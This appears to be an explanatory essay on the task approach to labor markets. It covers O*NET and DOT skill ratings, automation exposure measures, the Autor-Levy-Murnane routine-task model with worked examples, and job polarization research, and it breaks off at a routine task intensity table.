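# Jobs as Bundles of Tasks: How Skills Relate to Pay and to Estimates of Automation Exposure

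## How economists break a job into tasks and skills

Economists who use the task approach to study labor markets treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. The approach spread after 2003, when economists first used it to explain how computers had changed jobs and pay. They have since used it to estimate what robots and artificial intelligence might do. The much-quoted 2013 estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation is part of this research, as are most of the scores that researchers now give occupations for their exposure to AI. Many of these figures rely on the same two US Department of Labor databases, so any flaws in the databases affect the figures too.

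### The puzzle of computers and pay

From around 1980, the pay of American college graduates rose relative to everyone else's as computers spread through workplaces. Individual industries, firms and plants that adopted computers also used more college-educated labor. Economists called this skill-biased technological change, meaning that new technology raises the demand for skilled workers more than for others. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) took up an existing criticism that this phrase labels the correlation without explaining its cause. Years of schooling, the usual measure of skill, cannot show what computers do in an office to make graduates more valuable there. They therefore looked at the tasks people do at work, and argued that computers take over those that follow explicit rules.

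Economists usually write production as an equation relating output to quantities of labor and capital. Autor (2013), in *The "task approach" to labor markets*, pointed out that such an equation doesn't separate what an input is from what it does, and that a machine in it either replaces a type of worker or assists that type. At an airport check-in desk, however, the same technology replaces agents in some activities and assists them in others. Kiosks print boarding passes and assign seats, which gate agents used to do, while computers also let an agent quickly find another flight for a stranded passenger.

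### Tasks, skills and occupations

Autor defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a capability that a worker has and applies to tasks. A worker who is good with numbers, for example, produces a reconciled account only by doing the reconciliation. The distinction matters because employers reassign tasks when prices or technology change, so workers can keep all their skills and still lose the tasks they were paid to do.

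An occupation is a category of jobs in an official classification. Its skill intensity is how much of a given skill it requires, which researchers measure with a rating or a rank.

Economists can describe a job as a list of tasks or as a profile of skills. A bookkeeping clerk's tasks are to enter invoices in a ledger, reconcile the ledger with the bank statement, prepare the payroll, chase customers who pay late and explain a discrepancy to the owner. The clerk's skill profile might be high on facility with numbers, middling on reading and speaking, and low on originality and manual dexterity. Analysts can use the task list to identify which parts of the job a technology could do. If software can match bank lines to ledger entries, for example, they can cross off that task and see what remains. They can't cross off parts of the skill profile in this way, but they can use it to compare the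 clerk with people who do none of the same tasks. Researchers need that comparison to study which skills employers pay for, or where a displaced clerk might find similar work.

### Where the ratings come from

The older of the two databases is the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), which the Labor Department first issued in 1939 to help public employment offices match people to vacancies. Its examiners visited workplaces and followed a handbook to rate more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 scales, covering things like training time, physical demands, aptitudes and temperaments. Some scales were objective and others required judgment. Visits were expensive, and for the 1977 edition officials reused most ratings from earlier editions, often from the 1950s and 1960s. The DOT covered factory jobs much more thoroughly than service jobs.

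In 1998 the department replaced the DOT with the Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, which relies mainly on questionnaires. Staff sample employers, who pass the forms to randomly chosen workers in the occupation under study. Each worker answers only some of the questions, which takes about half an hour, and the department publishes the average answers for the occupation. Analysts handle questions that proved too abstract for workers. Eight of them rate each occupation on 52 abilities, working from written descriptions of the job. In 2008 the department also moved the skills questionnaire from workers to analysts because workers found it confusing.

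Most of the knowledge, skill, ability and activity items have two ratings. Importance runs from 1 to 5, and level, which measures how much of the item a job needs, runs up to 7. To help people rate level consistently, the scale has anchors, which *O\*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates* (Crawford, Reeder and colleagues, 2021) describes as examples placed near the bottom, middle and top. O\*NET OnLine's *Browse by Abilities* defines manual dexterity, for example, as the ability to move the hands quickly, or hand and arm together, to grasp, manipulate or assemble objects. Its published anchors in 2018 were screwing a light bulb into a socket (about 1), packing oranges in crates as fast as possible (about 4) and performing open-heart surgery (near the top).

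O\*NET also lists the tasks in each occupation. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 task statements across 1,016 occupations, or about 18.5 each. Workers report whether a task applies to their job, how often they do it and how important it is, without being told what "important" means. A task is core if at least 67 percent of workers call it relevant and its average importance rating is 3 or more. Otherwise, it is supplemental.

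### From ratings to a score

To compare occupations, researchers have to reduce each one's ratings to a single number, usually a weighted average. They multiply each level by a weight, add the products and divide by the sum of the weights. The example below uses invented ratings to compare how demanding two jobs are across three items.

| Item | Clerk: level | Clerk: importance | Salesperson: level | Salesperson: importance |
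|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number facility | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Negotiation | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Finger dexterity | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, the bookkeeping clerk scores (5 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 3.0 and the salesperson scores (3 + 4 + 3) / 3 = 3.33, so sales looks like the more demanding job. With importance as the weight, the clerk scores (5×5 + 2×2 + 2×1) / (5 + 2 + 1) = 31/8, or 3.88, and the salesperson scores (3×3 + 4×4 + 3×3) / (3 + 4 + 3) = 34/10, or 3.4, so bookkeeping looks more demanding.

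Importance weights have a defect of their own, because importance and level measure nearly the same thing in O\*NET. The average correlation between them is 0.92 over 161 items and 809 occupations. Weighting one by the other therefore comes close to squaring the rating, which favors lopsided jobs like the clerk's over evenly spread ones. The choice of weights can also make a large difference with task lists. For massage therapists, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that language models (the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots) could help with 44 percent of the work measured by number of tasks, with supplemental tasks given half weight, and 16 percent measured by working time.

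### Weak points that every later study inherits

Unlike pay, skill ratings have no units, so a dexterity rating of 4 isn't twice a rating of 2 in any defined sense, and the steps between ratings may not be equal. The speaking scale, for example, has used explaining tourist attractions as its anchor at 2, interviewing job applicants at 4 and arguing a case before the US Supreme Court at 6. The second step is plainly larger than the first. Anchors this extreme also leave the top of the scale almost empty. In one full version of the database, 81 of 130,249 average ratings were 6.5 or higher. Autor and colleagues dealt with the lack of units by converting each DOT rating into a percentile of its 1960 distribution. That is defensible, but it limits what a result can mean. A rise of ten points means that employment moved toward occupations that ranked higher in 1960, but it doesn't measure how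 much more of the skill those occupations need.

Researchers also have wide freedom in choosing which descriptors to use. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, a critique of the 47 percent estimate, count 246 descriptors in O\*NET, excluding the task statements. That allows about 2.45 million different combinations of three. Autor, who has used both databases for years and considers them powerful proxies for what people do at work, wrote in 2013 that he was "at best only moderately comfortable" with them, because their complexity and opacity leave researchers' choices so unconstrained. How much harm this does depends on the concept being measured. At least a dozen descriptors measure something close to general reasoning, and since their scores rise and fall together, swapping one for another changes little. The choice matters more for creativity, which could be represented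 by originality, fine arts, design or visualization, because there is no reason to expect these descriptors to rank occupations alike.

Both databases also give only one average per occupation, so they don't show how the work of one bookkeeping clerk differs from another's. Autor considers this a serious loss because differences among people with the same job title are probably a large part of how skills and tasks match up. Fixed ratings also hide change over time. German surveys of individual workers' tasks show that most of the shift in the country's work between 1979 and 1999 happened within detailed occupations, so ratings fixed for each occupation would miss it.

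Asking workers directly can also mislead researchers, as Autor admits it misled him. He and the sociologist Michael Handel once asked a sample of Americans how much of their day they spent on short, repetitive tasks, hoping to identify work that machines could take over. Cleaners, guards and food-service workers reported about as much of it as clerical workers did. Mopping a floor is repetitive for a cleaner, but it required vision and adaptability that computers of the time lacked. Autor suggested asking people which concrete tasks they do and having outside experts judge which of them a machine can do.

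The lists are also based on American jobs. Coelli and Borland cite studies that applied the American automation probabilities to other countries, including Australia, Finland, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Africa, and a World Bank report that did so for 40 developing countries. This assumes that a clerk in Johannesburg spends the day much as a clerk in Ohio does.

O\*NET's data also go out of date. When Crawford and colleagues reviewed 222 anchors in 2021, nobody had revised them since the mid-1990s. They rewrote 60, in part because some anchors referred to obsolete technology such as the videocassette recorder. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release added new answers from workers and occupational experts for 208 of the 912 occupations that have such data. If that is a typical year, a full round takes more than four years, which is slow for research on AI.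 In December 2025, staff updated the work-style ratings of 891 occupations with a quicker method that combines AI and expert judgment, but a rating may now differ between releases because the method changed. The U.S. Department of Labor seems aware that O\*NET's data can be out of date, and its *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026) asked the public in June for advice on making O\*NET more timely and more detailed.

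Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations for a project called TaskNet and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET (Nordqvist, 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*). The interviews matched 75 percent of the tasks that O\*NET does list (EconoTimes, 2026, *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database*). With about 22 people interviewed per occupation, the other 25 percent may just be tasks those workers didn't do or didn't mention. The small sample is less likely to explain the 79 additional tasks, which are left out of any exposure score based on O\*NET for those six occupations.

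### Automation risk, exposure and job loss

People often confuse automation risk, exposure and job loss in public discussion. Automation risk is the estimated probability that a whole occupation or job could be automated. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Job loss occurs when employers actually cut positions.

If software could handle six of a clerk's ten tasks, the job's exposure is 60 percent. The risk of automating the whole job could still be close to zero if the other four tasks need a person. A 60 percent risk would mean a 60 percent chance that machines could do all ten. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who produced the 47 percent figure, wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Coelli and Borland quote that disclaimer, but they also quote a sentence in which the pair called substitution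 in the high-probability occupations likely "relatively soon".

Cost is one reason a firm may not use a machine for a task the machine could do. Nissan used robots heavily when it built cars in Japan but far less in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. The robots could do much the same things in both countries, Autor notes, so a feasibility score would have been the same for both.

Demand also affects how much labor a firm needs after it automates some tasks. Suppose software halves the time a clerk needs for tasks that fill half the working day. Each client's books then take three quarters as long. If the firm keeps the same clients, it needs a quarter fewer clerk hours, but if lower prices bring in a third more business, it needs as many as before. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) make the same point about prices and demand in *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature.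 They also criticize exposure measures for leaving out the economic, legal, ethical and social conditions that determine whether and how fast anyone adopts a technology, and they conclude that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for the exposed workers.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found that exposure scores account for some, but far from all, of the differences in generative AI use between occupations and tasks. In most of the occupations and tasks where people used generative AI, fewer than half of the workers used it.

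## Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003): computers take over routine tasks

Autor and colleagues started from what a computer does to explain why employers wanted more graduates as computers spread. They treated the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns into fabric by following instructions punched onto cards, as arguably the first computer. Modern computers are far faster and cheaper, but in the authors' view they still carry out stored instructions exactly and work on symbols, which for the loom were holes in cards. Whether a computer can do a task therefore depends on whether somebody can write the instructions.

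### Routine and nonroutine tasks

A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules that a programmer could write down, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether it is routine. Long division is tedious for most adults but easy to program. Most adults can easily drive through city traffic or read a scrawled check, but in 2003 programmers couldn't specify how to do either. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this difficulty in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a driver may sense that a pedestrian is about to step off the curb but be unable to list the signs, so a programmer can't turn them into rules.

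Autor, Levy and Murnane also divided tasks into manual and cognitive ones, which gives four categories. They split the nonroutine cognitive category further into analytic tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and interactive tasks, such as managing people.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service (a bank teller's, for example). Computers replace much of the labor. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, forming and testing hypotheses, selling, managing others. Computers make the workers more productive. |
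| **Manual** | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labor. | Janitorial work, truck driving. Computers do little either way. |

Machines had been replacing people in repetitive manual work since the Industrial Revolution. Computers began to replace them in routine office work too, whereas nineteenth-century technology had greatly increased the demand for clerks. Computers help with nonroutine cognitive tasks mainly by making information easier to get. For instance, a lawyer who can search the literature thoroughly does better research. Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers to have little effect on the work of janitors and truck drivers, and made no firm prediction about it. Later economists considered this kind of work important in explaining job polarization, the growth of high-paid and low-paid occupations while the middle shrinks.

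A machine can take over a task without copying everything a person does. Cash machines replaced much of bank tellers' work, even though they don't verify signatures or make polite conversation. Firms can also make a task easier to program by controlling its surroundings, as when an assembly line delivers every windshield to the same spot.

The authors knew that computers might eventually take over more kinds of tasks. They wrote that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerization, and in a footnote they described neural networks, programs that learn to recognize patterns, as a developing technology that had so far mattered little. Frey and Osborne later changed the model to let computers do nonroutine tasks as well.

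### The model

The formal model has three assumptions:

1. Computers replace labor more easily in routine tasks than in nonroutine ones.
2. Routine and nonroutine tasks are imperfect substitutes, so a firm can't simply do more of one and skip the other.
3. More routine input makes nonroutine work more productive.

The authors put them into a single equation for output, Q, which sells at a price of 1:

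Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) × L_N^b

Here L_R is routine labor, L_N is nonroutine labor, C is computer capital, and b, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to nonroutine work. Because C is added to L_R, a unit of computer capital perfectly replaces a unit of routine labor. This is stronger than the first assumption requires, but Autor, Levy and Murnane chose it for simplicity. Multiplying the two kinds of input together satisfies the other two assumptions.

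The price of computing, p, falls for technical reasons outside the model. If routine labor cost more per unit than computing, firms would hire nobody for routine tasks, and if it cost less, they would buy no computers. As long as firms use both, the routine wage w_R must equal p.

Firms pay for each input what one more unit of it adds to output. Let θ be the amount of routine input, from people and computers together, per unit of nonroutine labor: θ = (L_R + C) / L_N. The two wages are then

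w_R = (1−b) × θ^(−b) and w_N = b × θ^(1−b)

Since w_R = p, the first equation gives θ, and substituting θ into the second gives the nonroutine wage, w_N. When computers get cheaper, θ rises, so w_R falls and w_N rises.

Workers choose between routine and nonroutine tasks by comparative advantage. Suppose a worker can produce either r units of routine work or n units of nonroutine work. Nonroutine work pays better if n × w_N is greater than r × w_R, so workers whose n/r is above the wage ratio w_R/w_N do nonroutine work and everyone else does routine work.

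If b = 0.5 and the computer price is 0.5, the first equation gives θ = 1, so both wages are 0.5 and the cut-off is 1. If the price falls to 0.4, θ rises to 1.5625, the routine wage falls to 0.4 and the nonroutine wage rises to 0.625. The cut-off is now 0.4 / 0.625 = 0.64, so everyone with a ratio between 0.64 and 1 switches to nonroutine work. The table shows the effect on four invented workers.

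| Units the worker can produce | Ratio n/r | Pay when p = 0.5 | Pay when p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 routine or 12 nonroutine | 1.2 | 6.00 (nonroutine) | 7.50 (nonroutine) |
| 10 routine or 8 nonroutine | 0.8 | 5.00 (routine) | 5.00 (nonroutine) |
| 10 routine or 7 nonroutine | 0.7 | 5.00 (routine) | 4.38 (nonroutine) |
| 10 routine or 5 nonroutine | 0.5 | 5.00 (routine) | 4.00 (routine) |

Switching limits the loss but doesn't always prevent it, and the worker with a ratio of 0.7 still earns less after changing jobs. Routine input per unit of nonroutine labor has risen by 56 percent even though fewer people do routine work, because computers supply all of the increase. If graduates tend to have the higher ratios, as Autor, Levy and Murnane supposed, their relative pay rises. The model has no unemployment, and switching between the two kinds of work costs nothing, so it describes where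 workers end up but leaves out the hardship of the move.

A fall in computer prices across the whole economy gives researchers only one case to study. To get more cases, Autor, Levy and Murnane gave each industry its own value of b, so that some industries rely more on routine work than others. All industries face the same computer price, but those that started with more routine work should buy more computers. They should then cut routine labor and add nonroutine labor faster than other industries.

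### The test on American data, 1960 to 1998

To measure tasks, Autor and colleagues picked five of the 44 scales in the DOT.

| DOT scale | What it stands for | Examples from the examiners' handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nonroutine analytic tasks | Adding two-digit numbers (lowest); overseeing aerodynamic analyses for aircraft design (highest) |
| Direction, control and planning | Nonroutine interactive tasks | Prosecuting a case in court; commanding a fishing crew |
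| Set limits, tolerances or standards | Routine cognitive tasks | Operating a billing machine; checking a bottle's dimensions with gauges |
| Finger dexterity | Routine manual tasks | Packing fruit; attaching hands to watch faces |
| Eye-hand-foot coordination | Nonroutine manual tasks | Driving a bus; pruning trees; gymnastics |

They attached these ratings to workers aged 18 to 64 in the census and in the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, and grouped the workers into 140 industries. The ratings are centile ranks in the 1960 distribution, so each kind of task averaged 50 in that year. For the main results, they kept each occupation's rating fixed at its 1977 value, so an average changes only when people move between occupations.

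The first prediction held up. Industries that did more routine work in 1960 used computers more in 1997. If an industry's routine share was 10 percentage points higher in 1960, the proportion of its workers who used a computer in 1997 was, on average, about 13 percentage points higher. The 1960 share accounts for only a tenth of the variation in how industries ranked by computer use.

The next table gives the changes in task averages between 1970 and 1998, in centiles.

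| Task | All workers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | +6.8 | +2.9 | +16.2 |
| Nonroutine interactive | +11.5 | +3.1 | +31.8 |
| Routine cognitive | −8.7 | −4.2 | −16.6 |
| Routine manual | −4.3 | −3.2 | −14.0 |
| Nonroutine manual | −4.9 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

These numbers are a little rough because the 1970 figures come from the census and the 1998 figures from the household survey. For 1980, when both are available, the two sources differ by up to about two centiles for all workers and about three for women. The direction of change is still clear. Both routine measures rose during the 1960s and then fell, and most of the later change took place within industries rather than through jobs moving from factories to offices.

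Autor, Levy and Murnane then compared industries. In the 1990s, when computer use grew 10 percentage points more per decade in one industry than in another, the first industry's analytic average rose about 1.2 centiles more per decade. The average industry gained 2.5 centiles per decade, while by the same equation an industry with no growth in computer use would have gained almost nothing. Here too, computer use accounts for only a small part of the differences between industries, 4 percent.

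The 1960s serve as a check because few workplaces had computers then. If the industries that later computerized were already changing in the same direction, something other than computers was probably responsible. None of the four estimates for the 1960s is statistically distinguishable from zero. The check is fairly convincing for routine tasks, because the routine cognitive estimate is −3.9 in the 1960s, −11.0 in the 1970s and −17.6 in the 1990s, and the routine manual estimate has the opposite sign in the 1960s from later decades. It is less convincing for analytic tasks, because the estimate is 7.5 in the 1960s and 9.1 in the 1970s, a difference well within the margin of error.

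The authors had to rely on the growth in computer use between 1984 and 1997 even for earlier decades, which weakens this comparison. They repeated it using computer investment in each decade and found the same pattern. Investment in capital of all kinds explained little, which suggests that computers in particular were behind the change.

### Changes within education groups and occupations

The results so far could arise without computers changing anybody's tasks if firms that bought computers hired more college graduates, who do less routine work. To check this, Autor, Levy and Murnane looked at workers with the same amount of schooling. Between 1980 and 1998, high-school graduates and people with some college moved away from routine work within their industries, and moved faster where computers spread faster. The estimates for college graduates and high-school dropouts point in the same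 direction but are too imprecise to be strong evidence. They suggest that college graduates were already near the extremes of the task scales and had little room to move.

Changes within education groups accounted for 78 percent of the shift toward interactive tasks that accompanied computer use, and for an even larger share of the change in both kinds of routine task. For analytic tasks the share was only 24 percent, so most of that change came from hiring better-educated people.

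Jobs can also change while their titles stay the same. The Labor Department's career handbook for 1976 described secretaries as people who mostly typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. In the 2000 edition, many of them trained new staff, did research on the internet and had taken over duties from managers. To find out how common this was, the authors compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the DOT across 470 occupations. In occupations where computer use grew faster, examiners recorded larger falls in routine cognitive tasks and larger rises in interactive ones. The link to computer use was borderline for analytic tasks, and the authors found none for routine manual tasks.

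Examiners had reassessed occupations covering 73 percent of employment, selected partly because they expected those occupations to have changed. Autor, Levy and Murnane assumed that the rest had stayed the same, so they regard their estimate as a lower bound.

### Where the 60 percent comes from

The best-known number in the paper is that computers can explain 60 percent of the growth in demand for college-educated workers. It takes four steps to compute:

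1. The authors estimate how the college-educated share of workers varies with the task averages, across industries and across occupations. They count graduates plus half of the people with some college.
2. They apply this relationship to the task changes that computer use predicts for 1980 to 1998. The college share should then rise by 3.65 percentage points per decade, with 2.21 points coming from movement between occupations and 1.44 from changes within them.
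3. They convert this into growth of college-educated employment relative to other employment, which comes to 2.29 log points a year (a log point is roughly 1 percent).
4. They compare it with a standard estimate of how fast demand grew, worked out from the numbers and pay of the two groups. That estimate is 3.81 log points a year, and 2.29 / 3.81 = 0.60.

The last step depends on how easily employers can swap graduates for other workers. Autor, Levy and Murnane use the literature's consensus value, at which a 1 percent rise in graduates' relative pay reduces their relative employment by 1.4 percent. If employers couldn't swap them at all, as the first three steps implicitly assume, the share explained would be above 90 percent. If the value were 2, it would be 52 percent.

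In the abstract, Autor and colleagues give the 60 percent figure for 1970 to 1998, but the calculation covers only 1980 to 1998 and includes changes within occupations. For the full period they could count only movement between occupations, which explains 20 to 25 percent. They also write in the abstract that changes within occupations account for almost half of the effect, but the calculation gives just under 40 percent. In the 2001 version of the paper, they had put the explained share for 1970 to 1998 at 30 to 40 percent.

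A bigger problem is that the 60 percent rests on predicted task changes, which imply a larger rise in demand for graduates than the observed changes do. The same calculation using the observed changes for 1980 to 1998 gives 1.51 log points a year, or about 40 percent. Within occupations, the observed changes contributed nothing, because a fall in analytic tasks offset the fall in routine ones. For the 60 percent to be right, computers must have raised demand for graduates within occupations while something else lowered it. That is possible but can't be confirmed from the DOT. Autor, Levy and Murnane called the exercise "primarily illustrative", since it treats computers as an outside cause when firms decide on computers and tasks together.

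### Do the scales measure routine work?

Choosing five scales out of 44 leaves a lot of room for judgment, and some of the choices are questionable. The mathematics scale is supposed to measure nonroutine work, but the handbook's middle-level example for it is computing discounts and interest, and the paper's own table lists calculation as a routine task. Finger dexterity is also a doubtful measure of routine work, since surgeons need it as much as fruit packers do. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann (2013), in *Changes in workplace tasks in Germany*, point out that the measure presumably includes nonroutine tasks.

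Autor and colleagues anticipated the complaint. For each of the four kinds of task in their industry comparison, they combined their chosen scale with three plausible alternatives, using a statistical method that extracts what the four scales have in common, and reran the comparison. Most of the pattern held, but two results got weaker. Computer use now predicted a significant fall in routine cognitive tasks only in the 1990s. It also predicted a significant rise in interactive tasks in the 1960s, when it should have predicted none, and the estimate for that decade was larger than the one for the 1970s.

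Autor, Levy and Murnane answered that the alternative scales fit their concepts less well, but conceded that the choice of variables matters. I don't think the first answer settles much, because they both chose the original scales and judged the fit. The fall in routine cognitive work is central to their argument, and the evidence for it before 1990 depends heavily on a single DOT scale.

### Women's entry into work

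The large number of women entering paid work during these decades can't by itself explain the shift away from routine tasks. Women in 1970 did more routine work than men and much less analytic and interactive work, so adding more women in the same occupations would have shifted the averages toward routine work. But women also had more education than before and longer careers, which could have changed the mix of tasks without computers.

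The possibility that women moved into different occupations for reasons other than changing demand is harder to dismiss. In the table of changes, women's averages moved more than three times as far as men's on all five measures, and their interactive average rose by 32 centiles, against 3 for men. Autor, Levy and Murnane think a change in demand would produce this pattern, because a group that is entering work quickly will fill the kinds of jobs that are growing. They got similar results when they ran their comparisons separately for each sex, and allowing for the proportion of women in an occupation barely changed the findings within occupations.

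The one exception was among women, for whom the link between computers and interactive tasks was positive but not statistically significant. Women's work changed the most in interactive tasks, and a good part of that change may have had causes other than computers, like better access to management jobs. *Explaining Women's Success* (Black and Spitz-Oener, 2007) found that women's analytic and interactive tasks also increased relative to men's in West Germany.

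### Later evidence from workers and job advertisements

The 2003 paper's weakest evidence was on changes within occupations, and other researchers have since found better data. West Germany had surveyed workers about their own tasks several times since 1979. Spitz-Oener (2006), in *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, sorted the survey's tasks into the same five categories and calculated the share of tasks in each category that each worker performed. Routine cognitive work, for example, consisted of calculating, bookkeeping, correcting texts or data, and measuring. A worker who did only the first two would score 50 out of 100.

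Spitz-Oener found that occupations required more complex skills than in 1979, and that they had changed most where computers spread fastest. An earlier version, *Are Skill Requirements in the Workplace Rising?* (Spitz-Oener, 2004), reported that the link with computers also held among workers of similar age or education in the same occupation. In the published article, changes within occupations accounted for about 36 percent of the rise in workers' education, compared with around 50 percent in the earlier version. By contrast, the changes within occupations observed in the DOT added nothing.

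The German survey was not designed to separate routine from nonroutine tasks, and its questions changed from one round to the next. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann classified the same answers in three different ways and reached different conclusions about how German work had changed. They also describe a study by Antonczyk and colleagues, who followed Spitz-Oener's method as closely as they could for 1999 to 2006 and found that routine cognitive tasks increased while interactive tasks stayed level. The trend may have changed, but the new survey also asked about different tasks, so it is hard to tell which explains the result.

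In *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (2017), Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues used about 4.2 million job advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They counted words associated with each of Spitz-Oener's task categories, including synonyms they added. They assigned advertisements to occupations using software that treats job titles as similar if they appear near the same words, so "icu nurse" and "rn coordinator" both count as registered nurses.

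Between the early 1960s and the late 1990s, words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 1.01 to 0.57 per thousand, and words for interactive tasks rose from 3.36 to 5.83. Changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine tasks as movement between occupations did. In *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2020) extended the series back to 1950 and found a larger shift away from routine work than earlier research had, much of it within narrowly defined job titles. *The changing nature of work in the US* (2020), a World Economic Forum column on this research, gives the example of managers, whose work became more analytic and interactive, and less routine, over the century.

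One advantage of advertisements is that employers wrote them at the time, while trying to hire someone. The three newspapers come from just two cities, but Atalay and colleagues found that the advertisements covered occupations in roughly the same proportions as the census and that their results weren't due to the large cities. They can't as easily rule out a change in how employers write. A firm may stop mentioning filing because every applicant expects it, even though the new employee will still have to do it.

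The same team also asked how much these changes matter for pay. Between 1960 and 2000, the earnings of men at the 90th percentile rose by 42 log points relative to those of men at the 10th. Changes in tasks accounted for 23 of those points when the researchers let the tasks in each occupation change over time, and for 4 when they kept each occupation's tasks fixed, as most studies do.

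## From routine tasks to wages: the work of Acemoglu, Autor and Dorn

The 2003 model has only two kinds of work, so cheaper computers lower the pay of one and raise the pay of the other. But nonroutine work in the United States included both cleaning offices and practicing law, at opposite ends of the pay scale, while many routine jobs, such as bookkeeping, typing and running a factory machine, paid middling wages. Goos and Manning (2007), in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, pointed out that replacing routine workers should therefore lead to job polarization. They named this pattern and found it in Britain from the late 1970s to the late 1990s.

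The pattern was not only British. In 16 Western European countries, middle-paid occupations lost about 9 percentage points of employment between 1993 and 2010, according to Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) in *Explaining Job Polarization*. High-paid occupations gained nearly 6 points and low-paid ones nearly 4. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs made up 60 percent of employment in 1979 and 46 percent in 2012, as Autor (2015) reported in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*

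### Three groups of workers on a line of tasks

Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, built a model with low-, middle- and high-skill workers in which the middle group's wages can fall relative to those of both other groups. They replaced the two kinds of work with a continuous line of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1 in order of complexity. Any group can do any task, but more skilled workers have a comparative advantage in more complex tasks, meaning that their lead over the group below grows as tasks become more complex.

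Firms give each task to the workers who can do it at the lowest cost. This produces two cut-offs, I_L and I_H. Low-skill workers do all tasks below I_L, middle-skill workers do those between I_L and I_H, and high-skill workers do all those above I_H. At each cut-off, the two neighboring groups cost the same per unit of output.

Acemoglu and Autor assume that the economy spends the same amount on every task, so a group that does 20 percent of the tasks earns 20 percent of total income. If Y is total income and L, M and H are the numbers of workers in the three groups, the wages are

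w_L = I_L × Y / L

w_M = (I_H − I_L) × Y / M

w_H = (1 − I_H) × Y / H

Now suppose machines become cheap enough to take over a band of tasks in the middle, of width B. The middle group's wage becomes (I_H − I_L − B) × Y / M. The group has fewer tasks to do, so its labor gets cheaper, and firms start using it for some tasks just below I_L and just above I_H that the other two groups used to do. As a result, I_L falls and I_H rises.

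The table illustrates this with an invented economy of 100 workers. Machines take over 15 percent of the tasks, the lower cut-off falls from 0.20 to 0.18, and the upper cut-off rises from 0.65 to 0.68. Total income grows from $6 million to $6.75 million because production becomes cheaper.

| | Low-skill (30 workers) | Middle-skill (50 workers) | High-skill (20 workers) | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
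| Share of tasks before | 20% | 45% | 35% | 0% |
| Pay per worker before | $40,000 | $54,000 | $105,000 | |
| Share of tasks after | 18% | 35% | 32% | 15% |
| Pay per worker after | $40,500 | $47,250 | $108,000 | |

If income had grown by the same amount but nobody had switched tasks, middle-skill pay would have fallen further, to $40,500. Switching spreads part of the loss to the other groups. Low-skill pay stays roughly level only because total income grew by an eighth. Without that growth, low-skill workers would earn $36,000, even though machines took over none of their tasks.

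The model always predicts that middle-skill workers' wages will fall relative to those of both low-skill and high-skill workers. Whether low-skill workers gain or lose relative to high-skill workers depends on which jobs the displaced workers move into. A former payroll clerk can start work as a cleaner sooner than as a lawyer, so Acemoglu and Autor thought it more likely that displaced workers would compete mainly with low-skill workers, whose wages would then fall relative to those of high-skill workers.

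Acemoglu and Autor placed machines in the middle of the line because routine jobs had been concentrated there, but their equations also allow machines to take over tasks elsewhere on it. A technology that took over complex tasks would instead lower the relative pay of the high-skill group. The model holds the number of workers in each group fixed, so it leaves out people who respond to falling pay by getting more education.

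### Measuring routine work in local labor markets

Acemoglu and Autor's model explains how the middle can shrink, but not why the displaced workers should end up in service jobs. In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, Autor and Dorn (2013) looked at what consumers buy. They define service occupations as jobs that involve helping or caring for people, including food service, cleaning, security, childcare and home health care. Machines could make many goods more cheaply, but a cheaper television is a poor substitute for a haircut. If computers replace routine workers more easily than goods replace services in people's spending, workers without a college education move from routine jobs into services, and pay in services rises relative to routine work.

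To find out where this should happen fastest, Autor and Dorn needed one number for how routine each occupation was. They used the same five DOT scales as the 2003 study, but combined them into three scores. The routine score averages finger dexterity and setting limits, tolerances or standards. The abstract score averages mathematics and direction, control and planning, and the manual score is eye-hand-foot coordination. The routine task intensity index is then

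RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing, so RTI is the logarithm of the routine score divided by the product of the other two. Here it is for two occupations, with invented scores on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | Routine / (manual × abstract) | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerk | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
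| Cleaner | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

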